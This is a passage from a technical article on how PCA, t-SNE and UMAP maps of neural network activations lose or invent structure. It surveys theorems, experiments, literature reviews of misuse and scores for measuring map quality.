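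A projection can avoid such overlaps by tearing the data, as standard t-SNE and UMAP may do. A world map tears the globe along a line through the Pacific, so places on either side of the line end up at opposite edges. Lui and colleagues describe the choice between overlaps and tears in terms of precision and recall. Overlaps reduce precision, the share of a point's neighbours on the map that were also its neighbours in the original space. Tears reduce recall, the share of a point's original neighbours that are still its neighbours on the map. The researchers proved that no map, continuous or not, can have both perfect precision and perfect recall throughout a region with a higher intrinsic dimension than the map.

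How much precision a map loses depends heavily on how many dimensions it removes. Suppose activations evenly fill an *n*-dimensional ball of radius *R*, and two of them count as neighbours if they are less than *r* apart. A PCA map shows the ball's shadow. A small disc of radius *r* at the centre of the shadow contains a whole column of activations, most of which are far from the middle one. If *r* is small compared with *R*, the precision there is about

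$$\frac2n\left(\frac rR\right)^{n-2}$$

If *r* is a tenth of *R*, this is 6.7% for a three-dimensional ball and 0.04% for a five-dimensional one. Lui and colleagues proved that any continuous map that does not stretch distances has at least one place where precision is roughly this low or lower. Precision may be higher elsewhere, and they note that their bound does not directly apply to t-SNE, which may not be continuous.

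### Crowding in large datasets

Since a dataset is finite, any map can give every activation in it a separate position. But with enough points, some must still land close together. Li and Mossel worked this out for *n* points chosen at random on a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, where *n* is at most 2*ᵈ*. With high probability, all the points are at least 0.2 apart. Yet on any map contained in a disc of radius *B*, almost every point has another point within a distance of

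$$\frac{3Bg}{\sqrt n}$$

where *g* is a number that grows with *n*, as slowly as one likes.

The proof divides the map into a grid. With a million points and a grid of 100 × 100 cells, at most 10,000 points can be alone in their cells. At least 99% of the points therefore share a cell with another point, and two points in the same cell are at most a cell's diagonal apart, or 1.4% of the map's width. In the original space, the same two points are at least 0.2 apart, or 10% of the sphere's diameter. In 512 dimensions, even the closest pair would typically be more than 1 apart.

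This result is about distances and does not imply that the map loses any neighbours. Points that share a cell could be each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, since even nearest neighbours are far apart there. The result also depends on the points being random. A trained network often produces similar activations for similar inputs, and a map can reasonably put those activations close together.

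### How many neighbour graphs fit in the plane?

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, study whether a map can preserve neighbours. They represent a dataset as a graph that links every two neighbours, and look for a map with a threshold *r* such that linked points are less than *r* apart and unlinked points are at least *αr* apart. If *α* = 1, a reader could recover every link by measuring distances on the map. If *α* = 0.5, unlinked points may be as close as half the threshold, so some may look like neighbours.

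For *α* = 1, they proved that all but a tiny share of the possible graphs on *n* points need at least *n*/15 − ¼ dimensions, which is more than 2 once there are 34 points. The proof counts the graphs that a map could show. 34 points form 561 pairs, each linked or not, so there are 2⁵⁶¹ possible graphs. A map of 34 points has only 68 coordinates, and whether two points are closer than the threshold depends on the sign of a quadratic formula in those coordinates. There is a known limit on how many combinations of signs such formulas can produce. It implies that maps can represent at most about 2⁵⁰⁹ of the graphs, or fewer than one in 10¹⁵.

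In 1989, Reiterman, Rödl and Šiňajová proved in *Embeddings of Graphs in Euclidean Spaces* that most graphs with *n* points need at least *n*/15 dimensions when the dot product of two points decides whether they are linked. Snoeck and colleagues cite the same bound for links decided by distance, for graphs of 37 or more points, which is enough to rule out the plane. But their appendix gives the bound as *n*/15 − 1, which rules out the plane only from 46 points.

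Snoeck and colleagues also proved a more general result that does not assume ordinary straight-line distance on the map. It uses the doubling dimension of a space, the smallest whole number *D* such that 2*ᴰ* balls of half the radius can always cover a ball. Four half-size discs cannot cover a disc, because their total area only equals the disc's and they would have to overlap, but eight can. The plane therefore has a doubling dimension of 3. For at least 82 points, almost all graphs need a doubling dimension of at least

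$$\frac{\log n-2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}$$

With *α* = 1, this exceeds 3 only above 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million points. With *α* = 0.5, it takes about 67 million.

Smaller maps can fail too. The formula gives such large numbers because it has to hold for every space with the same doubling dimension as the plane. Applying the idea of the proof directly to the plane gives a much stronger result. Suppose we have 1,000 points and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to link them. Almost certainly, any two points are either linked or have a neighbour in common, so they can be at most 2*r* apart on the map. All the points then fit into a square with sides of 2*r*. If we divide the square into nine equal cells, two points in the same cell are less than *r* apart, so with *α* = 1 they must be linked. At least one cell contains 112 or more points, which must therefore all be linked to one another.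 But the largest such group in a random graph of this size almost certainly has fewer than 20 points, so the map almost certainly cannot exist. With *α* = 0.5, the same argument works with 36 cells and a group of 28.

The greater weakness of these theorems is that they concern random graphs. In the coin-toss graph, each point has about 500 random neighbours. In a typical UMAP graph, each point has closer to 15, and two neighbours of the same point are often neighbours of each other because they come from the same part of activation space. If a set of activations lay on a flat sheet, a two-dimensional map could show every link correctly, even if no map could do so for many other graphs.

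Snoeck and colleagues give a bound for random graphs in which every point has the same small number of links. With 16 links per point and *α* = 1, it rules out the plane only above about 19 million points. The six-neighbour argument applies to much smaller graphs. If 10,000 points have 16 random links each, most of them have 16 neighbours with no links among them, and only five such neighbours fit around a point in the plane. This result also depends on the links being random.

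A map can fail to keep neighbours even when the data form pronounced clusters. Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs in which points in the same cluster are linked more often, and found that the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours still usually grows with the number of points. For well-separated clusters, though, their formula rules out a two-dimensional map only when the number of points is impractically large. With ten equal clusters, links between 90% of pairs within a cluster and 10% of pairs in different clusters, and *α* = 1, that would take about 10¹⁹ points. The result is also consistent with earlier proofs that t-SNE can separate clear clusters, because a map can keep clusters apart while scrambling the neighbours inside them.

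Testing the graph of a particular dataset would be more useful. But *Universal geometric non-embedding of random regular graphs* (2025) notes that deciding whether a map with a distance threshold can show a given graph is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large graph. No such map exists if some point has six neighbours that are not linked to each other, but the absence of such a point does not prove that a map exists. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how large a share of the neighbourhoods a map could keep.

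### What low intrinsic dimension changes

The best reply to these results is that real activations may occupy only a low-dimensional part of their space. If they lie on a gently curved sheet, which has an intrinsic dimension of 2, a map can flatten it with little loss. In the language model studied by Karkada and colleagues, the representations of the calendar months lie on a closed loop, so a map can place them on a circle and keep them all in order.

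Estimates for whole layers are much higher. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated intrinsic dimension peaks at about 19 to 22 in each of six language models. Their vectors have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates, so the data seem to use only 1–3% of the available dimensions. But 20 dimensions is still about ten times as many as a map has, enough to make the crowding problem severe. If points are spread evenly through a 20-dimensional region, doubling the radius around a point takes in about a million times as many neighbours.

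These estimates come from a method called TwoNN, which compares the distances *T*₁ and *T*₂ from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. At a single point, its estimate is

$$\hat d=\frac{1}{\ln(T_2/T_1)}$$

and the software combines the results for many points. If the points evenly fill a plane, the second neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions, it is only 1.035 times as far, because there is so much more room at slightly larger distances.

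Schulte and Rügamer argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) that such estimates do not measure the true intrinsic dimension. On data of known dimension, TwoNN and a related method gave values that were too low, and the error grew sharply as the dimension increased. They also proved that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, which is true of most common layers. Yet the estimates rose in the early layers of the image and language models they examined.

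Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise in estimated dimension in the language models to the distances between activations. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and compared the vectors of the last token. In the early layers, the distances to near and slightly farther neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratio closer to 1 and raised the estimate. For instance, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1, the estimated dimension is about 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances raises it to about 20.5. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over different directions.

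The strict definition of intrinsic dimension has no practical use for someone making a map, because it concerns what happens as distances shrink to nothing, while a map shows distances between actual activations. By that definition, a language model's activations have dimension zero, because a finite vocabulary and texts of limited length produce only finitely many separate points. The scale of the sample also affects how many dimensions the data appear to have. A slab measuring 1 × 1 × 0.001 is three-dimensional, but points sampled a tenth apart would look as if they came from a flat sheet. If a layer stretched the thin direction a thousandfold, the true dimension would stay at 3, but the sample would start to look three-dimensional. A rising estimate can therefore reflect a change in the data at the scale of a map even if the true dimension has not changed.

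The figures of 19 to 22 are therefore not reliable counts of dimensions, but they indicate that a typical activation's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it, which an evenly filled flat map cannot reproduce. Some parts of a map may also lose more than others. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds, possibly with different intrinsic dimensions, so a map might show one class fairly accurately and distort another.

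Even data with an intrinsic dimension of 2 may not have an accurate two-dimensional map. The surface of a sphere is two-dimensional, but by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any flat map of it must either tear the surface or make some points overlap.

### Spheres and hyperbolic planes

A map can also be drawn on a sphere, which can hold data that form a closed surface without tearing them. It has room for at most four equidistant points, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. As in the plane, six separate neighbours do not fit around a point, because lines that leave the point at an angle spread apart more slowly on a sphere than in the plane. The sphere has a finite doubling dimension, so the general bound by Snoeck and colleagues still applies. The 1989 theorem by Reiterman and colleagues shows that a sphere cannot represent most graphs with more than 45 points, because a position on a sphere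 has three coordinates and a distance threshold there is equivalent to a threshold on the dot product.

The hyperbolic plane is a surface on which lines spread apart faster than on a flat one. A circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius, so there is far more room far from the centre. The plane's doubling dimension is infinite, so the general bound does not apply. A point can have 100 neighbours, no two of which are neighbours of each other, once the distance threshold for neighbours reaches about 7 times the surface's radius of curvature. Snoeck and colleagues cite a proof that the hyperbolic plane can represent trees, which are graphs that branch without forming loops, with almost no distortion of their distances. It may therefore suit activations that form a hierarchy, such as animals, then dogs, then breeds.

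The hyperbolic plane is still a two-dimensional surface, so any continuous map from a three-dimensional region to it must send some distinct points to the same place. The counting argument also applies, because three coordinates can specify a point on the surface and a quadratic formula can again test the distance. For 60 points, maps on the hyperbolic plane can represent at most about 2¹⁴⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁷⁷⁰ possible graphs.

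Hyperbolic maps are also hard to show on a screen. Four points placed evenly around a circle of radius 10 are nearly equidistant on the hyperbolic plane, with the longest distance about 4% greater than the shortest. A common display, the Poincaré disc, compresses the plane into a disc by shrinking distances more and more towards the edge. There the four points form a square, with each corner within 0.01% of the disc's radius from the rim. A reader who judges distances by eye will see the square's diagonals as 41% longer than its sides, the same difference as on a flat map.

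## Which patterns on a map are made by the algorithm?

t-SNE and UMAP can distort data even when it already fits in the plane. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on a two-dimensional dataset, which a plain plot would have shown perfectly. Both methods kept the clusters separate but misrepresented their densities and the distances between them. Because no dimensions had to be removed, these errors came from the algorithms.

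Activations have no original picture to compare a map with, but an algorithm's formulas show which patterns it can create, exaggerate or hide. Most proofs of this kind are about t-SNE.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

t-SNE receives its information about the data through the neighbour weights. If we add the same constant *C* to every squared distance, the weight of point *j* as a neighbour of point *i* becomes

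$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}=p_{j|i}$$

The constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the factor cancels. This is true for any width *σᵢ*, so the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity also ends at the same value. All the weights stay the same, and the software produces the same map from the same starting layout.

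If two groups of activations have a squared distance of 1 between members of the same group and 9 between members of different groups, then members of different groups are 3 times as far apart as members of the same group. Adding 91 to every squared distance gives 92 and 100, which reduces this ratio to √(100/92) ≈ 1.04, but the map still shows the two groups just as clearly.

Data with these shifted distances always exist. We can give each activation its own extra coordinate, equal to √(*C*/2) for that activation and 0 for all the others. Any two activations then differ in two of the extra coordinates, which adds *C*/2 + *C*/2 = *C* to their squared distance. Real activations may contain something similar, since every photograph has details that no other photograph shares.

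### Clusters that look stronger than they are

Bergam and colleagues used this property to construct what they call impostor datasets. They measured the strength of the clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The point's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score of the dataset is the average over all points. In the example above, the score falls from (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 to (10 − 9.59)/10 ≈ 0.04.

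They proved that this can happen to any clustered dataset. For any fraction, however small, there is an impostor with that fraction of the original silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 could come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

The researchers also built an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets were almost indistinguishable, although the clusters were far weaker in the impostor.

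An impostor has the same groups as the original because the construction keeps the order of all the distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours. The theorem therefore shows that a reader can't judge the strength of a cluster from a t-SNE map, but it doesn't show that t-SNE creates clusters where the data has none.

Running PCA first breaks the exact cancellation, because PCA discards many of the small directions that hold the added constant. But in tests with 1,000 points from two groups in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores after PCA.

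### Opposite maps from nearly identical data

Adding a large enough constant to the squared distances between points in any dataset, then rescaling them, makes all the distances close to 1. If we do this to two datasets with completely different t-SNE maps, the datasets become almost identical, but their maps don't change.

Bergam and colleagues proved that this works for any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points. They demonstrated it by changing the distances between 200 equidistant points in several ways. The squared distances in any two versions differed by at most about 1%, but the maps looked nothing alike.

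They chose these small changes to produce particular maps, and random errors of the same size would be unlikely to produce the same maps. The result matters for activations because distances in high dimensions are often nearly equal, so differences that look negligible can determine the whole layout.

### When the best layout is a single point

When all the activations in a dataset are equidistant, t-SNE assigns every pair the same weight in the original space. It can match those weights on the map only by putting every point in the same place, because at most three separate points in a plane can be equidistant.

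Li and Mossel proved a similar result for points chosen at random on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly equidistant from one another. As the number of dimensions grows, the best layout almost certainly squeezes all the points into a tiny region. Their proof allows the number of points to grow almost exponentially with the number of dimensions.

However, the proof assumes that every point has the same fixed width *σ*. Standard t-SNE narrows the widths until it reaches the chosen perplexity, which amplifies small differences between distances. In the researchers' experiments with 1,000 points and a perplexity of 30, the layout of 20-dimensional data shrank during early exaggeration but then expanded again. The final layout shrank noticeably only for 100,000-dimensional data. Even then, a reader might miss this because plotting software usually enlarges a map to fill the frame.

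### What t-SNE is guaranteed to show

Other theorems are more encouraging. As Li and Mossel report, Linderman and Steinerberger proved that clusters that are well separated in the data contract rapidly on the map during early exaggeration, and Arora, Hu and Kothari proved that round, well-separated clusters end up apart on the map.

The second guarantee can apply even when points in different clusters are barely farther apart than points in the same cluster. For round clusters with a variance of 1 in each of *d* coordinates, the centres must be at least about *d*^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 512 dimensions, this is about 4.8. At that separation, two points in the same cluster are typically √1,024 = 32 apart, and two points in different clusters are typically about 32.4 apart. A difference of about 1% could therefore be enough, although the omitted factors may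 raise the requirement considerably.

These guarantees seem to conflict with the collapse result. To compare them, Li and Mossel considered random points on a high-dimensional sphere with a band around the equator removed, which leaves two separate caps. Their theorem implies that the best layout squeezes all the points together, while the theorem by Arora and colleagues suggests that t-SNE should show two clusters.

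They offer three explanations, which may all be partly true:

- The whole map is tiny, but enlarging it reveals two clusters. Within each cluster, the local arrangement is still wrong.
- The clusters are separate at the end of early exaggeration, which is the stage that Arora and colleagues analysed, and the later steps spoil the result.
- The software stops at a useful layout that is not the best one according to the objective. If so, t-SNE works well partly because it fails to minimise its own score.

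In an experiment with 1,000 points in 20 dimensions, the final map clearly separated the two caps but showed no meaningful arrangement inside either. This mainly supports the first explanation, but the layout also changed a lot after early exaggeration, so the researchers don't rule out the second.

The guarantees have practical limits too. The proofs use an exaggeration factor proportional to the number of points, whereas the usual factor is 12. They also show only that strong clusters in the data appear on the map, not that clusters on the map were strong in the data. And some real clusters don't meet the conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang, Chen and Corander, who found well-clustered datasets that t-SNE failed to show properly even after reasonable tuning.

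### Is ignoring a constant a flaw?

There is a good argument that t-SNE should ignore a constant added to all squared distances. Suppose each activation has 2,000 coordinates of pure noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, besides its meaningful ones. The noise adds about 40 to every squared distance, give or take 1.3. Squared distances of 1 within groups and 9 between them become about 41 and 49, so the groups get a low silhouette score. t-SNE removes the 40 and shows the groups clearly.

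Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this possible benefit. They made t-SNE maps of two groups of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The maps looked much the same throughout that range, even as the distances between points became nearly equal.

But t-SNE cannot remove the part of the noise that varies from pair to pair. If the squared distances within a group were all close to 1, random differences of about 1.3 would largely determine which members appear as neighbours. The map could show the two groups correctly while the arrangement within each was mostly noise.

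The cancellation can therefore help someone who asks whether a layer distinguishes cats from dogs at all, since they may want to find a small but consistent difference. But t-SNE discards the information needed to tell how strongly the layer separates them.

### How one extra point can hide two clusters

Bergam and colleagues also found that adding a single point can remove clusters from a t-SNE map. They sampled 400 points from two round groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of all the others, the clusters disappeared. PCA still showed both groups, with the extra point between them. t-SNE also lost the clusters when they repeated the experiment with 5,000 points.

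The extra point does so much damage because it is the nearest neighbour of most of the others. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the group centres are 20 apart, the typical squared distance is 4,000 between points in the same group and 4,400 between points in different groups, but only about 2,100 between any point and the overall mean.

Without the extra point, t-SNE needs narrow bell curves to reach a perplexity of 30, and almost all of a point's neighbour weight stays within its own group. With the extra point, about half of each point's weight goes to that one neighbour. t-SNE then has to widen the bell curve to spread the remaining weight enough to reach the same perplexity, and about a tenth of the total goes to the other group. The attraction within each group that kept the two groups apart is weaker, and all the points are drawn towards the same place.

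At a perplexity of 1, the effect is complete because all of each point's weight goes to its nearest neighbour. The researchers constructed two datasets, one with a silhouette score of 0 and the other with a score of about 0.42, that have exactly the same possible t-SNE maps when each includes a point at its mean.

They then tried a similar attack on 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. To make each artificial point, they divided the articles into two groups by *k*-means and averaged one of the group means with ten random articles. These points linked articles in ways that contradicted the five topics. Adding 220 of them, about a tenth of the dataset, could halve the silhouette score of the original articles on the map.

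It was a deliberate attack, and 220 points is a lot. But researchers may create a similar problem by accident if they plot averages together with individual activations. In high dimensions, an average is usually closer to its members than they are to one another. For example, 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 are all 1.41 apart, but each is 0.995 from their mean.

### Gaps and cluster sizes

Even when two clusters really are separate, the width of the gap between them may depend entirely on the settings. Suppose 50 activations are identical, and another 50 are identical to one another but different from the first 50. The best t-SNE map has two dots, separated by a gap of

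$$\sqrt{e^{D^2/2\sigma^2}-1}$$

where *D* is the original distance between the two groups. This looks as if a larger distance would give a wider gap, but the search for the right perplexity makes *σ* grow in proportion to *D*. The original distance therefore has no effect. At a perplexity of 60 the gap is about 4.2, and at 90 it is about 1.2, whether the groups were originally 1 apart or 1,000.

A map of real activations is more complicated, since each cluster has some width and other clusters push on it. But the example shows why comparing gaps is risky. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as unsuitable for judging distances between clusters or how well separated labelled classes are. They consider both methods suitable for finding clusters and for seeing whether classes are mixed.

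Cluster sizes on a t-SNE map are unreliable for a similar reason. If two distant clusters have the same number of points in the same arrangement, but one is ten times as wide, t-SNE ignores the difference in scale, and its objective does not favor drawing either one larger. The activations in a tight cluster on the map are therefore not necessarily especially similar.

Clusters with more points tend to cover more of the map, because each additional point repels the others. A wide region of water on an activation atlas may therefore mean that many of the sampled patches showed water, rather than that the network responds to water in many different ways.

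### Outliers that return to the crowd

t-SNE is also unable to show how remote an extreme outlier is. Because an outlier's own neighbour weights always add up to 1, the pairs that include it have a total weight of at least 1/(2*n*) in a dataset of *n* points. On the map, the outlier's share of the weight shrinks as it moves away. If it moves too far, that share falls below what the original weights require, and the attraction pulls it back.

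Bergam and colleagues used this argument to derive a limit on the gap between an outlier and the other points. They divided the width of the widest empty band separating the outlier from all the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than that). For large datasets, this ratio can't be more than about 3.27 on any finished t-SNE map. If the other points are spread 10 units across, the empty band can be at most about 33 units wide, even if the outlier was a million times as far away in the original data.

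In practice the compression was much stronger. The ratio was seldom above 0.2 on the researchers' t-SNE maps, and some outliers landed among the other points. PCA roughly preserved the ratio. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles, about one for every two articles, left the topics as distinct on the t-SNE map as before.

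Jeon and colleagues, by contrast, list t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for identifying outliers, based on a user study by Xia and colleagues in which people did best with these methods. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an outlier. For Jeon and colleagues, identifying outliers includes deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster, for example to find wrong labels. A map that keeps neighbours together can help with that, but a t-SNE map is a poor way to find an activation that is far from everything else.

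### Smooth paths and broken loops

A series of gradually changing activations can look like a smooth path on a map, but the path may make the steps look smaller than they are. Suppose eleven activations are evenly spaced along a straight line, with a squared distance of 1 between adjacent points and 100 between the two ends. Adding 9,900 to the squared distance between every pair of points gives a second dataset, in which these values are 9,901 and 10,000, so the ends are only 0.5% farther apart than adjacent points. t-SNE draws the same path for both datasets, although a single step in the second is almost as long as the distance between its ends.

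The algorithm can also make the opposite error and break a continuous path. Li and Mossel ran t-SNE on 1,000 points from a circle, which fits perfectly in the plane. Most points kept their neighbours, but the map showed a curve with two ends. Li and Mossel note that other settings can easily produce a closed loop. If a t-SNE map cut the loop of calendar months in the same way, a reader might conclude that the language model represents the year as a line with a beginning and an end.

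The maps got worse as the dimension of the sphere increased. In three dimensions, nearby points mostly stayed together, but in five, many points appeared next to others from distant parts of the sphere. Some of this loss is unavoidable on any flat map, but the break in the circle was avoidable. Bergam and colleagues also cite earlier work by Im, Verma and Branson, which concluded that t-SNE is better at revealing clusters than the shape of a manifold.

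### Does UMAP make the same patterns?

Adding a constant to the squared distances has only a small effect on UMAP. In the earlier example of three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, adding a very large constant changes the link weights from 1, 0.41 and 0.17 to about 1, 0.46 and 0.13. Each point also keeps its links, because the order of the distances stays the same.

When Bergam and colleagues gave UMAP the blood cells and the impostor dataset, both maps showed similar clusters, though in different positions. UMAP also produced very different maps when given the slightly altered versions of 200 equidistant points.

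Adding a single point at the mean damaged UMAP's map less than t-SNE's, probably because the added point can take up only one of each point's 15 or so links. Adding several points could still change the clusters' shapes considerably. UMAP also hid distant outliers, often deep inside a cluster, while t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge. A cluster on a UMAP map may therefore contain activations that have little in common with the rest.

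These are preliminary experiments, not proofs. Damrich and Hamprecht likewise say their analysis of UMAP's loss does not guarantee faithful maps. They advise researchers to test any finding from a UMAP map experimentally.

### How often do researchers over-read maps?

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Of these, 65% compared clusters on a map, 48% gave meaning to its axes or larger regions, and only 7% discussed outliers.

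These percentages are not error rates, because most of the papers used PCA, whose axes and large distances can be interpreted with better justification than those of t-SNE or UMAP. Cashman and colleagues say it was common to interpret distances between clusters even with methods that don't preserve them, but they don't give a count. They also found papers that treated the axes of nonlinear maps as meaningful, and one that used the four quadrants of a map to define four clusters.

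In the most common workflow, researchers started with known groups and took the groups' separation on the map as confirmation that the measurements could distinguish them. The review suggests training a classifier on the full data instead, since flattening the data discards information that could separate the groups. Many papers also didn't report settings such as perplexity, so readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had tried several maps and kept the one that best fitted their hypothesis.

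Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the study of interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the papers gave no specific reason for the choice of method. The reviewers counted a use as a misuse if the method was unsuitable for the task. The method was usually suitable when the task was finding neighbours or clusters, but much less often when it was judging distances, densities or the separation of classes. t-SNE accounted for the most misuses, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS were also misuses.

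This is good evidence that researchers often choose the wrong kind of map, but weaker evidence that their conclusions are false. The review did not reanalyse the original data. It judged each method as a whole because few papers reported their settings, and its classification of outliers is debatable. Hyeon Jeon is an author of both reviews, so they are not fully independent, and neither focuses on maps of neural network activations.

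Warnings seem to have had little effect. Papers published after two influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP, from 2016 and 2019, showed a similar pattern of misuse to earlier papers. When Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who used such maps, several described t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", meaning that authors could use them without expecting reviewers to object.

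## How is the loss on a particular map measured?

The errors that t-SNE and UMAP tend to make have to be measured separately for each map. Whoever made the map usually still has the original vectors, so software can compare the distances and neighbours among those vectors with those on the map. Researchers have proposed many scores for this comparison, and a map can do well on one and badly on another.

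### Comparing distances

For a PCA map, the usual score is the share of variance explained. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes, from largest to smallest, it is

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

The result depends on what the researcher counts as the total. For example, the 49.1% that de Bodt and colleagues report for the mouse brain cells is a share of the variance kept by an earlier PCA step. That step reduced 3,000 genes to 50 dimensions and kept 62.6% of the variance, so the map shows only about 31% of the variance in the 3,000 genes.

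Other methods have no such axes, so researchers compare distances instead. Let *dᵢⱼ* be the original distance between two points and *eᵢⱼ* their distance on the map. Normalised stress divides the squared errors that MDS minimises by the squared original distances:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-e_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}$$

A perfect map has a stress of 0. Doubling its size raises the stress to 1, although the arrangement of the points stays the same. The scale of a t-SNE or UMAP map is arbitrary, so its stress means little unless the researcher rescales the map first.

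De Bodt and colleagues also use a measure called σ-distortion, which is unaffected by scale. It takes the ratio *ρᵢⱼ* = *eᵢⱼ*/*dᵢⱼ* for every pair, divides it by the average ratio *ρ̄*, and averages the squared deviations from 1:

$$\text{average of }\left(\frac{\rho_{ij}}{\bar\rho}-1\right)^2$$

If the map halves half of the distances and multiplies the rest by 1.5, the σ-distortion is 0.25.

A rank correlation checks only whether the distances are in the right order. The software ranks all *m* pairs of points by their original distance and again by their distance on the map. If *gₚ* is the difference between the two ranks of pair *p*, and there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

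$$1-\frac{6\sum_p g_p^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Suppose four pairs of points have original distances of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and distances of 1, 2, 4 and 5 on the map. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.85, because the map shortens the longest distance relative to the others. A Shepard diagram plots the original distances against those on the map, showing which distances the map distorts. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Topic Models and Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (2023), a comparison of text maps, bases one of its scores on this diagram.

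### Counting the neighbours that survive

Neighbour recall compares two lists for each point. Let *Nᵢ* be the *k* nearest neighbours of point *i* in the original space and *Mᵢ* its *k* nearest neighbours on the map. The average over all *n* points is

$$Q(k)=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|N_i\cap M_i|}{k}$$

where the top of the fraction counts the points that are in both lists. If two of a point's five neighbours survive on a map of 1,000 points, its recall is 0.4. The map has lost 60% of the neighbours, which sounds bad. But a random arrangement would keep only 5 of every 999 on average, or 0.5%, so the map does about 80 times better than chance.

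The comparison with chance shows that the map isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the map is good. With 100,000 points, the same two surviving neighbours would be 8,000 times chance, and a reader would still be wrong about three neighbours in five. De Bodt and colleagues correct for chance by using a scale on which 0 is a random map and 1 is a perfect one:

$$R(k)=\frac{(n-1)\,Q(k)-k}{n-1-k}$$

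In the example with 1,000 points, this gives 0.397, almost the same as the recall. The correction matters more for large neighbourhoods, because even a random map has a recall of about 0.5 when *k* is 500. To get one number for all neighbourhood sizes, de Bodt and colleagues average *R*(*k*) with weights of 1/*k*, so that close neighbours count most.

### False neighbours and lost neighbours

Recall treats a near miss as a complete failure. If a point's sixth-nearest neighbour takes the place of its fifth, the recall falls by as much as if the replacement came from the other end of activation space. Trustworthiness distinguishes the two cases by penalising each false neighbour according to how far down the original list it was:

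$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\;\sum_{j\in M_i\setminus N_i}\big(r_{ij}-k\big)$$

The inner sum covers each point *j* that is a neighbour of point *i* on the map but not in the original space, and *rᵢⱼ* is the rank of *j* by distance from *i* in the original space. The fraction in front makes the worst possible score 0.

If a map has 1,000 points and each point keeps two of its five nearest neighbours, recall is 0.4. Trustworthiness also depends on how far away the three false neighbours were in the original space. If their original ranks were 6, 7 and 8, the penalties are 1, 2 and 3, and trustworthiness is 0.999 when this holds for every point. If the ranks were 400, 600 and 900, it is 0.62.

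Continuity uses the same formula as trustworthiness, with the two spaces swapped. It penalises each original neighbour that is missing from a point's nearest neighbours on the map, and the penalty grows with that neighbour's rank on the map. Overlaps mainly reduce trustworthiness, and tears mainly reduce continuity.

The formula for trustworthiness is easy to get wrong. *Deep Recursive Embedding for High-Dimensional Data* (2021) defines the rank in it by distances on the map. That can't be right, because a false neighbour is by definition among the *k* nearest points on the map, so no penalty would be greater than zero.

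A high score can also make a map seem more accurate than it is. A random map of 1,000 points has a trustworthiness of about 0.5 for *k* = 5, not 0. Even at 0.9, a point's five nearest neighbours on the map are on average about 100 places too far down the original list. Scores also depend on *k*. *ENS-t-SNE* (2022) uses the common choice of seven neighbours, while *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections* (2026) averages over neighbourhoods of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to half the dataset. The two papers' scores are therefore not comparable, even though they have the same name.

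### The elephant in the cell maps

The choice of score was central to a dispute about maps of single cells, which biologists make from the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that t-SNE and UMAP maps distort this data so badly that they are counterproductive even for exploration.

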